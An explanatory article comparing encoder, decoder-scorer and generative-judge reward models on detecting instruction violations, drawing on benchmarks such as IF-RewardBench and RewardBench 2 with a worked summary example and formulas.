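# Does the architecture of a reward model change how well it detects violations of instructions?

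## What is an instruction violation, and which kinds of model try to catch one?

An instruction violation occurs when a language model's response fails to meet a requirement in its instructions, for example by exceeding a word limit or mentioning a topic the user ruled out. Developers want to catch violations automatically because they train language models on far more responses than people could read. Most tools for this are themselves language models. A reward model is trained to score responses, and developers can use the scores to train another model or to pick the best of its outputs. A verifier decides whether a response meets a stated requirement, and it can be a model or an ordinary program. Reward models and model-based verifiers come in three main designs, which differ in how they process text and what they output.

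### A worked example

Take the instruction "Summarise this report in under 100 words, in formal English, without mentioning prices". Suppose the report covers a distributor's year, and a language model responds:

> The company opened a second distribution centre in March and entered two new regional markets. Retail demand remained strong throughout the year, although supplier delays slowed deliveries in the autumn. Management raised the price of the standard package to 40 euros and expects steady growth next year.

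That is 47 words of formal English, and the last sentence gives a price. The response meets two requirements and breaks the third.

Each requirement is a constraint, and the list of them is a checklist. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark for models that judge instruction following, put this into a formula. A judge gives every constraint $c_k$ on the checklist a verdict $j_k$ of 1 (followed) or 0 (violated), and the quality of the response is the average:

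$$r_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

The 47-word summary above gets 1, 1 and 0, so its score is 2/3. A formal 140-word summary that left out prices would also score 2/3, so the checklist can't be used to rank one above the other. Wen and colleagues therefore count a response as better than another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and strictly better on at least one. Under that rule, a copy of the 47-word summary without the price would beat both summaries, but neither of the two would beat the other.

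Their taxonomy has seven categories of constraint. The word limit is a numerical constraint, and the ban on prices is a content constraint, like their example of an article that must not contain the keyword "happy". Formal English falls somewhere between their linguistic and style categories. They would also count the request to summarise as an "action" constraint, which the three-item checklist here leaves out because it is assumed to be met.

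Whether a response violates an instruction is clear for some constraints and a matter of judgement for others. A few lines of code can count words, but a search for the word "price" catches only some mentions of price and misses "the standard package now costs 40 euros". Wen and colleagues point out that code also struggles with a request for ten titles of at most eight words each, because the script must first find the titles. Judging formality takes a reader, and readers differ. In the first round of annotation for the benchmark, two people judging independently agreed on 92% of verdicts, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.67.

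If a detector receives a checklist of the instruction's constraints, it only has to check each one separately. Without a checklist, it has to find the constraints in the instruction itself and reach one overall verdict, which is usually harder.

### Tokens, attention and reading direction

All three designs are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention mixes information between tokens. The network computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another token's key sets a weight, and the first token's new vector is the weighted average of the values. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System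 1 Models*, a handbook on fast decision models, gives the standard formula:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the stacked queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function turns a row of numbers into positive weights that add up to one.

Bidirectional attention lets every token draw on every other, while causal attention lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, because the network sets all the other weights to zero. Most detectors put the instruction before the response, so under either pattern the word "price" in the response can draw on "without mentioning prices" in the instruction. Under bidirectional attention, the instruction's word "prices" also draws on the 40 euros in the response, layer after layer. Under causal attention it can't, because the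 instruction's vectors don't depend on anything that comes later. The last token in a causal model can still draw on the entire text, so designers usually take the verdict from there.

The attention pattern also constrains how a model can learn from raw text. Causal models learn by predicting the next token, the same way they generate text. Bidirectional encoders would learn nothing useful from this, because the next token would already be in their input, so they usually learn by filling in blanks. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model of the same name at Google, and most later encoders descend from it. During training, BERT predicts a hidden 15% of the tokens from the context on both sides.

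### The encoder with a classification head

A bidirectional encoder takes the instruction and the response as one sequence, with a marker token at the start and another between the two texts. After the last layer, the vector $h$ of the starting marker stands for the whole input. A small added layer, the classification head, converts it into probabilities:

$$p(\text{label} \mid x, y) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

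Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the response, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the network learns from labelled examples. The head produces two raw values, or logits, one for each label. For the worked example, suppose they are 0.4 for "followed" and 1.9 for "violated" (all scores for the example are invented). The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82, so the verdict is "violated". To find out which constraint failed, a developer can run the encoder three times, each with one constraint in place of the full instruction.

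This takes one pass through the network and produces no text. An encoder with a single-output head is also a scorer. According to Roitman, DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, is widely used as the base of reward models.

### The decoder-based scorer

The usual reward model starts from a causal language model, a decoder. Developers attach a linear layer with one output, the scalar head, and apply it to the final vector of the last token:

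$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}} + b$$

They then train it on pairs. For one instruction $x$ there is a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$, chosen by a person or by another model. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss from it in a few steps. Give every item a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and let item $i$ beat item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r_i}$, and the probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Making the observed choices as probable as possible then means minimising

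$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Let $y_l$ be the summary with the price and $y_w$ the same summary without it. If their rewards are 0.7 and 1.2, the model gives the better summary a 62% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.47. If training widens the gap to 3, the chance rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect on training.

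This loss depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. You therefore can't tell from a reward of 0.7 alone whether a response broke a rule; the number has meaning only next to the reward of another response to the same instruction. The loss also has no term for whether a response follows the instruction, so the model learns in the same way if annotators picked the winner for its prose. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as causal attention, a score at the last token and the Bradley-Terry loss, with the outputs at all earlier tokens discarded.

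A decoder can also give a score without any new head. The developer puts a question into the prompt, such as "Does the response avoid mentioning prices?", and takes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

$$s = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

Each log-probability is the word's logit $z$ minus a normalising term that is the same for both words. The term cancels and leaves $z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$. Each logit is in turn the product of the last token's vector with a stored vector for the word, so that

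$$s = (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h_{\text{last}}$$

*MIPR* (2026), a benchmark for product search, uses this identity to avoid computing logits for the whole vocabulary. The identity shows that both kinds of scorer take one weighted sum of the last token's vector, but the yes/no version inherits its weights from language pretraining, whereas the scalar head has to learn them. In the yes/no version, the prompt can also name the constraint, and a score of zero now means that the two words are equally likely. With logits of 1 for "Yes" and 3 for "No", the summary with the price scores −2, which the sigmoid converts to a 12% probability of compliance.

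### The generative judge

A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict, often after some reasoning. For the worked example a developer might use this prompt:

> Below are an instruction and a response. Decide whether the response meets this requirement: it does not mention prices. Go through the response sentence by sentence, then finish with "Yes" if it meets the requirement or "No" if it does not.

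The instruction and the response follow. The judge then generates something like: "The first sentence is about a distribution centre and new markets. The second is about demand and deliveries. The third states that the standard package now costs 40 euros, which is a price. No." A program takes the last word as the verdict.

The verdict depends on the reasoning written before it, because each token becomes input for the tokens that follow. When the judge writes "No", it has already picked out the offending phrase. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained such judges on mathematics and give an example that resembles a missed constraint. In a word problem, two streaming services cost 10 dollars *each*, and the proposed solution overlooks "each". A discriminative verifier, which outputs only a score, rated the solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier wrote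 out the expected calculation, found the error and gave a score of 0.0015. The paper presents this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Those decimals also show that a written verdict can carry a number. The judge samples a piece of reasoning $v$, and the score is the probability of "Yes" after it. Since reasoning varies from sample to sample and can itself be wrong, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues average over $K$ samples, normally 32:

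$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

Take the reasoning away and the yes/no scorer is left.

Many judges compare two responses (pairwise judging) instead of judging one alone (pointwise judging). Under the widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, the judge writes a short explanation and then gives a letter for the better assistant or for a tie. A pairwise verdict cannot show that both responses broke the rule. The MT-Bench prompt also lists instruction-following alongside helpfulness, depth, creativity and several other qualities, so a response can win despite a violation.

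### What "architecture" bundles together

When people compare "architectures" for this job, they usually compare several things at once.

| Design | Attention | Usual pretraining | Output | Reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional encoder | Both directions | Filling in masked tokens | Class probabilities, or a score | None |
| Decoder-based scorer | Causal | Predicting the next token | A score from a new head or from "Yes" and "No" | None |
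| Generative judge | Causal | Predicting the next token | Written text | Often |

Models with different designs also tend to differ in size and training data. Roitman gives indicative ranges of 100 to 600 million parameters (the learned numbers in a network) for encoder classifiers and 300 million to 70 billion for reward models. In an early leaderboard, published in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 80 public models, from 400 million to 70 billion parameters, which different groups had trained on different data by different methods. When one model on such a list beats another, the reason could be its design, size, training data or training method.

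Researchers can separate these factors, though it takes deliberate work. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) holds size fixed by presenting encoders and decoders in matched pairs at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. It also includes models that began as one kind and were then trained further as the other. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues kept the base model, data and loss the same and changed only how the reward is computed. One version used a scalar head. The other used an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable the response has become under the trained model than under a reference model. The implicit version depended more on exact wording and often generalised worse to paraphrased or translated responses. Scalar heads can also differ in where they take their input, and *AdaJudge* (2026) includes baselines that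 apply the same kind of head to either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. Reasoning is the easiest factor to isolate. Wen and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of two judges and changed nothing else in the set-up.

The common labels for reward models describe their output. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into discriminative models with a linear layer, generative models, and models that use an implicit reward. An encoder and a decoder with a scalar head both count as discriminative, although they differ in attention and pretraining.

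### Two older tasks with the same shape

Few studies directly compare how well the designs detect instruction violations, but two older tasks also require a model to process two texts together and decide how they relate.

Reranking comes from search, where a fast method fetches perhaps a thousand documents for a query and a slower model then rescores them by relevance. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019) describes feeding the query and passage into an encoder as one sequence and ranking passages by the head's probability of "relevant". A model that takes in both texts together is called a cross-encoder. Decoders are now used as rerankers too. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) turned the Qwen3 language models into rerankers that score a document by the probabilities of "yes" and "no". To detect violations, a reranker can be given the instruction as the query and the response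 as the document.

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check for a violation, the model takes the response as the premise and the constraint, rewritten as a statement, as the hypothesis. The response in the worked example contradicts the hypothesis "The text gives no prices", so the label "contradiction" signals a violation.

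Reranking is less similar to detecting violations, because relevance comes in degrees. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), for example, includes a prompt with a scale from 0, completely irrelevant, to 4, highly relevant. The usual measure of success, nDCG, is also graded. The version in *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) divides the relevance grade of each of the top ten results by the logarithm of one plus its position, adds these up, and compares the sum with that of the best possible order. A reranker can score well on this measure without deciding which results are acceptable. Many constraints require that kind of decision, since a response of 101 words violates a 100-word limit just as one of 400 words does. Tone is an exception, and Wen and colleagues suspect that yes/no verdicts suit style constraints badly.

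A response can be relevant and still break a rule. The summary with the price would deserve a 4 for relevance, since it covers the report faithfully. The instruction and the response also share the word "price", a match that would raise a document's score in a search engine but here is the violation. Newer rerankers come closer to checking for violations because they accept an instruction along with the query. The prompt in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) includes "Judge whether the Document meets the requirements", which is close to the wording of a violation check, though the requirements are still mostly about what a searcher wants to find.

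NLI has the crisp labels that reranking lacks, and contradiction often depends on a single negation or number, as violations do. Its weakness is that its hypotheses normally concern the world the premise describes, such as whether the company opened a centre or whether demand held up. "The text has fewer than 100 words" and "the text is formal" concern the text itself, and nothing the summary states about distribution centres entails or contradicts either.

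## How well do today's reward models and judges detect violations?

In IF-RewardBench (Wen et al., March 2026), which labels every individual constraint, the best judges come fairly close to people at spotting violations when they receive a checklist. Without one, they do worse, and dedicated reward models rank responses only a little better than chance. The 22 models tested include no bidirectional encoders, so the results cover only decoder-based scorers and generative judges.

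### What IF-RewardBench measures

The benchmark has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 include a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing orders and takes priority over the user's. Wen and colleagues took some instructions from 14 existing benchmarks and from users of a chat service, and had a language model write others by adding constraints to easy requests.

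For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses. Because all eight come from the same model, they are similar in style and quality, so a judge can't find the compliant one by picking the best-written. If a source benchmark supplied scripts for checking constraints, those scripts labelled the responses. Otherwise, two people judged each response independently, and an inspector settled disagreements. The responses followed 74.6% of their constraints.

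Responses were then paired using the labels. By the rule from the previous section, the better response in each pair did at least as well on every constraint and strictly better on at least one. Two annotators reviewed each pair and dropped the doubtful ones, for example where the worse response was better written or where both responses broke the same constraint but the worse one broke it less badly. They kept 71.2%, which left 9,145 pairs among 6,011 responses. The better response was the longer one in 49% of pairs, so length does not predict which response is better.

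To score verdicts on single constraints, Wen and colleagues use F1. For violations, precision $P$ is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall $R$ is the share of real violations that the judge reports. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A judge with a precision and recall of 0.68 catches about two thirds of violations, and about a third of the violations it reports are false alarms. The F1 for the "followed" class is computed the same way, but with "followed" as the answer to find.

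The two classes need separate scores because violations are the minority. A judge that always answers "followed" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.746 on the followed class, so its F1 on that class, pooled over all the constraints, is 2 × 0.746 / 1.746, or about 0.85. Its F1 on the violated class is 0 because it never reports a violation.

For rankings, the benchmark uses Kendall correlation. In its plain form this is

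$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that the judge puts in the right order and $D$ the number it gets backwards. Take the three summaries from the worked example: the one with the price, the 140-word one without it, and the corrected copy. The corrected copy beats both of the others, which aren't comparable with each other, so there are two pairs. A judge scores 1 if it gets both right, 0 if it gets one right and −1 if it gets neither. Wen and colleagues use a version called $\tau_b$, which adjusts for ties. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

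### Judging with a checklist

In checklist judging, a language model receives the instruction, the response and a list of constraints, and judges whether the response meets each constraint. The average verdict determines the response's rank. In overall judging, the model doesn't receive the list. The table shows results for some of the models. The general models are ordinary language models prompted to judge.

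| Judge | Type | F1, followed | F1, violated | Kendall, checklist | Kendall, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | General | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | General | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Qwen-3-32B | General | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
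| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 | 0.000 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Scalar reward model | – | – | – | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Scalar reward model | – | – | – | 0.124 |
| RRM-32B | Generative reward model | – | – | – | 0.072 |

If there were no ties, Gemini-3-Pro's Kendall correlation of 0.609 would mean that it put about 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 88% for people. The human figures come from annotators who did not help make the labels. Their F1 on the violated class was 0.744, which reflects how much people can disagree about whether a response violates a constraint. Gemini-3-Pro's F1 was only 0.063 lower.

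Weaker judges do worse mainly on violated instructions. Qwen-3-32B's F1 is 0.06 lower than Gemini-3-Pro's on followed instructions and 0.35 lower on violated ones. Half of the 14 general models in this test scored no higher on followed instructions than 0.85, the score of a judge that never reports a violation. This comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues compute F1 for each example and then average, which would probably lower that judge's score a little.

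Written reasoning helped GLM-4.6 much more than Qwen-3-32B. In checklist judging, turning off thinking mode lowered GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.284, but Qwen-3-32B's only from 0.285 to 0.253. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's score to 0.484 but barely changed Qwen-3-32B's.

Checking each constraint in a separate call can also make a judge more accurate. Wen and colleagues asked for all the verdicts in one pass. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this with separate calls. The metric was balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on followed constraints and on violated ones, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. With reasoning, separate calls raised GPT-4.1 from 70.4% to 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B from 69.9% to 77.4%. The gains were about as large without reasoning.

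IF-RewardBench may therefore understate what some judges can do with about five calls per response instead of one. It's less clear that this applies to the strongest judges. Wen and colleagues chose the single pass partly because earlier work had found that it suits reasoning models, and neither of the two models that Pan and colleagues tested is a reasoning model.

Slightly newer models have the same weakness on the rarer labels. For *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e", but the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree", which has an "e" in "near", "lone" and "tree".

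The humans labelled 555 constraints as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as not met, so a judge that always answers "met" is right 85.0% of the time.

The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%, only five more correct labels out of 653 than a judge that always answers "met". GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 80.9%, which is below that constant judge, so it must have wrongly marked down more satisfied constraints than it correctly labelled failures. The average of the F1 scores for the three labels separates the judges from the constant one much better. Always answering "met" gives 0.31, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 0.637. The judges did worst on partly met constraints, which they usually labelled as met.

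Lee and colleagues also ran each judge five times on the same input. GPT-5.2 with reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 14.7% of constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning did so on 5.2%. A single verdict on a borderline case therefore depends partly on chance.

### Judging without a checklist

Every general model that IF-RewardBench tested both with and without the checklist did worse without it. Gemini-3-Flash's correlation fell only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.513, but Qwen-3-32B's fell by more than half. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of finding the constraints in a complex instruction.

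Scalar reward models return one number for the whole response, so only this second test applies to them. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.133, which would mean it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The best dedicated generative reward model, RRM-32B, scored 0.072. Wen and colleagues conclude that dedicated reward models generalise poorly.

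The strength of the underlying model seems to explain much of the gap at the top of the table, so the gap doesn't show that scalar outputs are worse. Gemini-3-Flash is a far stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama underneath Skywork's scorer. When the underlying models are similar, the scalar models do better. Skywork's scorer gets 0.133, compared with 0.000 for Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge, and the 70-billion-parameter scalar model gets 0.124, compared with 0.054 for Llama-3.3-70B. These comparisons are also imperfect, because the reward models had extra training on preferences.

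The two groups also did different tasks. The general models compared every pair of responses, and Wen and colleagues used the results to rank the responses by Elo rating, the system used in chess. The scalar models scored each response alone. The general models' prompt also included instructions to put instruction-following first and disregard length. Scalar models have no such prompt, so their rankings depend on the preferences in their training data.

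The low scores come partly from 50 of the 842 instructions, in which the system prompt and the user often make conflicting demands. In one, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The correct response obeys the system prompt, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 preferred the one that obeyed the user. On these 50 instructions, GLM-4.6 had a Kendall correlation of −0.568 and Skywork's model had one of −0.489, so both ranked most pairs in the wrong order. They could have detected violations as well as they did elsewhere and still ranked the pairs wrongly by giving the wrong constraint priority.

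Poor ranking does less harm than one might expect when a judge only has to pick one good response. Wen and colleagues had each judge choose the best of eight responses to 300 new instructions without a checklist, and people checked the choices. The chosen responses met 85.4% of their constraints when Gemini-3-Flash was the judge, 81.7% with Skywork's model, and 79.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest judge.

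### Hard constraints and constraints that code can check

In IF-RewardBench, judges did best on numerical and format constraints. They did worst, and trailed humans by the most, on style and situation (requirements such as playing a given character). Conditional instructions ("if the work contains an animal, answer in English") and sequences of tasks were harder than plain lists of requirements. Rankings got worse as the number of constraints rose. They also got worse when stronger models had written the responses, so judging becomes harder as language models improve.

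Pan and colleagues also found that judges have difficulty with instructions to play a character, but in their tests format was difficult too. This is probably because they discarded every constraint on which four strong language models initially agreed, which would remove most of the easy format checks. The judges had different weaknesses. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was right on 88.6% of quantity limits, whereas GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, was right on 68.7%. Both were right on 79.0% of constraints on style and tone. Some of the labels used to score the judges are uncertain, since language models produced them and people agreed with only 85% of a sample.

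A program can check many numerical and format constraints without a model. *IFEval*, a benchmark from 2023, has about 540 instructions with 25 types of constraint that a program can verify, such as length, capital letters or valid JSON (a standard data format). IFBench, a harder successor, has 58 types. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), which used both benchmarks, FollowBench needs a strong language model to evaluate responses because it includes constraints on style, situation and content that code can't verify.

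Some constraints combine a mechanical part with one that needs understanding. The ten short titles from the previous section are one example, and Wen and colleagues give another, putting every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold. Three of their source benchmarks, which supplied 218 of the 842 instructions, came with scripts to check every constraint. The other three quarters of the instructions relied at least partly on human labels.

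A script also detects only the violations it was written to check for. In the worked example, a 90-word text about football passes the length check even though the instruction asked for a summary of a business report. *LIFT* (2026) makes this criticism of constraint checks in general and adds content requirements to its own benchmark. The gap matters most when developers train a model against such checks, which a later section covers.

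A reliable script takes less compute than any of the three designs and gives the same verdict every time, so the choice of architecture matters only for constraints that no such script can check. Constraints that a script can check are still useful for testing models, because the correct answer is known without human judgment.

### Picking the one response that complies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is such a test. It succeeds the reward model leaderboard described in the previous section and has six parts. One of them, Precise IF (for "instruction following"), has 160 prompts. Each combines a real user's question with one constraint that code can check, for instance a question about the root meaning of "politics" with a request for an emoji at the end of every sentence. Each prompt comes with four responses, only one of which meets the constraint. The model being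 tested has to rate that response highest, so guessing gives 25%.

As in IF-RewardBench, all the responses to a prompt come from the same language model. Malik and colleagues also removed constraints that tended to spoil the response, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, since it would then be unclear which response was better. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Type | Precise IF |
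|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative judge | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative judge | 57.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative judge | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 50.0% |
| Skywork-Reward (first version), Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative judge | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | Scalar | 41.9% |

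Neither type consistently scores higher. The procedure slightly favored the generative judges, because Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting them (picking the best of four responses, or rating each from 1 to 10) and reported the better result. With only 160 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about eight points.

The three Skywork models in the table are more informative because they share one design, a causal model with a scalar head. The first and second versions on Llama 3.1 8B differ by 24 points, and the main change in the second was preference data collected and curated on a larger scale. Replacing Llama with Qwen3 in the second version lowers the score by 16 points. Differences within this design are as large as almost any between designs.

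Malik and colleagues found the same in a controlled comparison, training scalar models with one method while varying the base model and the data. On Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, each of two preference datasets alone gave 31.9% on Precise IF, and the two together gave 44.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the first dataset alone gave 45.0%, the second 38.1%, and both together 44.4%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on both datasets scored 41.9%, so size made no visible difference. Each score is the best from several training settings, so small differences mean little, but the scores ranged over 13 points even though all the models had the same scalar design.

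Newer general models have since overtaken the scalar models on Precise IF too. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash scored 79.4%, GPT-5-mini 71.3% and Skywork's Llama-based model 64.4%. GLM-4.6 scored only 51.3%, although its correlation in overall judging on IF-RewardBench was twice the Skywork model's. A good score on single, mechanical constraints is evidently a poor guide to how well a model judges longer instructions with several constraints of different kinds.

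Among small models, scalar scoring still looks strong. On Precise IF, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 64.4%, while Qwen-3-8B scored 40.0% as a prompted judge. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) reports a similar gap in overall RewardBench 2 scores, with 87.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, 67.5% for Qwen3-8B and 73.2% for Qwen3-32B. Those scores cover all six parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and safety, so they show only that the scalar model is better at scoring in general.

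Special training hasn't yet made small generative reward models good at detecting violations. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reason with "breadth", which means covering many criteria, and "depth", which means working out the answer before checking the responses against it. Their model combining the two got 37.5% on Precise IF, where six other generative reward models with 7 to 16 billion parameters got between 24.4% and 40.0%. On a second set of code-checkable constraints, where the judge picks one of two responses and guessing gives 50%, the combined model got 57.4%. The best result there was 66.0%, from RubricRM-8B, which writes its own list of criteria before judging by it. RubricRM-8B got only 33.8% on Precise IF, so writing a list was not enough by itself. The comparison doesn't include scalar models.

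Zhang, Wang and colleagues class instruction-following as a subjective preference, for which they recommend breadth, even though code determined the right answers in both of these tests. Depth did no better, scoring 26.3% on Precise IF after the full training. Their baseline judge, which had neither kind of structured reasoning, improved from 64.7% to 74.0% on RewardBench 2 overall after reinforcement learning, but its Precise IF score fell from 34.4% to 29.4%. That drop of eight prompts out of 160 could be chance, but the judge showed no improvement in catching broken constraints despite its nine-point overall gain.

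## Does reading the text in both directions help?

When encoders and decoders of the same size learn from the same data, the encoders score about two to four points higher on natural language inference (NLI). Most of that lead seems to come from the encoders' pretraining on masked words, because rerankers do almost as well when they can read in only one direction. None of the experiments below tested instruction violations directly. They tested NLI, reranking, predicting human preferences and marking mathematical solutions.

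### Where the information goes

When the instruction comes first, as in the worked example, a causal model's vectors for the instruction can't reflect anything in the response. Information about the violation can appear only in the vectors for the response's tokens, such as "price" and "40 euros", and for any tokens after them. The last token's vector has to contain that information, along with whatever the model has computed about length and tone.

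In a bidirectional encoder, the representations of the instruction's tokens can also encode which constraints the response has met, and the model can use this information to compute its verdict at the starting marker.

This suggests that causal attention should make violations harder to detect. A causal model encodes a long instruction without access to the response, so the encoding can't reflect which constraints the response breaks. It also encodes the start of the response without access to the rest. If a response begins "Forty is the new figure for the standard package, in euros", the model's vector for "Forty" can't reflect the later words that show it is a price.

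A causal model can still compare every constraint with every word of the response, because for any two tokens, the later one can attend to the earlier one. The causal mask only affects where the result of the comparison is stored, and a network with dozens of layers has many chances to pass it to later tokens. The texts can also be put in any order. If a question such as "Does the response avoid mentioning prices?" comes after the response, its tokens can attend to the whole response.

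### Do reward models neglect the instruction?

Decoder-based reward models do seem to make little use of the conversation before a reply. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained one from Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people picked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They then deleted increasing amounts of the conversation before the reply, starting from the beginning. The model's preferences matched people's on 72.0% of pairs with the full conversation, 68.5% with 90% of it deleted, and 61.8% with 97% deleted, where guessing would give 50%. They also edited some conversations by hand so that a good reply no longer suited the request, and the model in effect missed the violation, still giving the reply a relatively high reward.

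In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) ran a similar test on the same dataset and blamed causal attention, saying that it keeps tokens from interacting with earlier ones. Causal attention actually keeps tokens from using later ones, and the last token, which produces the reward, can use the entire text.

Dou and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation, that the model learned a shortcut from its data. In HH-RLHF, the parts of a conversation that matter for judging a reply tend to come near its end, and the results with 97% deleted show that the replies alone partly predict which one people preferred. The same shortcut would be available to an encoder trained on the same pairs. Neither team trained one, so there is no evidence that an encoder would be less likely to rely on it.

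Their remedy also leaves attention causal. They had a language model mark the relevant parts of each conversation, and added a term to the reward model's loss that favours attention to those parts. They then trained one policy with this reward model and another with a standard one. The first policy's answers to requests for help won 38% of comparisons and lost 22%, with the rest tied. Its summaries won 62% and lost 29%. So developers can reduce at least some of the neglect through training, without letting the model read the text in both directions.

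### Encoders and decoders trained alike

The best-controlled comparison of encoders and decoders comes from Ettin, the suite of paired models from *Seq vs Seq*. The two models in each pair have the same layers and were trained on the same text, about 2 trillion tokens (a third of that for the largest pair). They differ only in attention and pretraining objective.

Some models switched sides after the full pretraining. Decoders received another 50 billion tokens of masked-word training with bidirectional attention, and encoders received 50 billion tokens of next-token training with causal attention. (The largest models got a third of this too.)

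The table shows results on two tasks. MNLI is a large natural language inference dataset on which the models read the premise and hypothesis together, and it is scored by accuracy after fine-tuning. The retrieval task uses web searches from the MS MARCO collection and is scored by nDCG multiplied by 100. For retrieval, the model turns the query and the document into vectors separately, so MNLI is much closer to checking a response against an instruction.

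| Model | MNLI, 150M | MNLI, 400M | MNLI, 1B | Retrieval, 150M | Retrieval, 400M | Retrieval, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 89.2 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
| Decoder | 85.6 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| Decoder retrained as encoder | 85.8 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 |
| Encoder retrained as decoder | 86.8 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 37.6 | 39.7 | 40.8 |

On MNLI, the 150-million-parameter encoder makes a quarter fewer errors than the matching decoder. It also beats the 400-million-parameter decoder, 89.2 to 88.2, and the 400-million encoder beats the 1-billion decoder. Among the smallest models, though, a 68-million decoder scores slightly higher than a 32-million encoder, 83.9 to 83.4.

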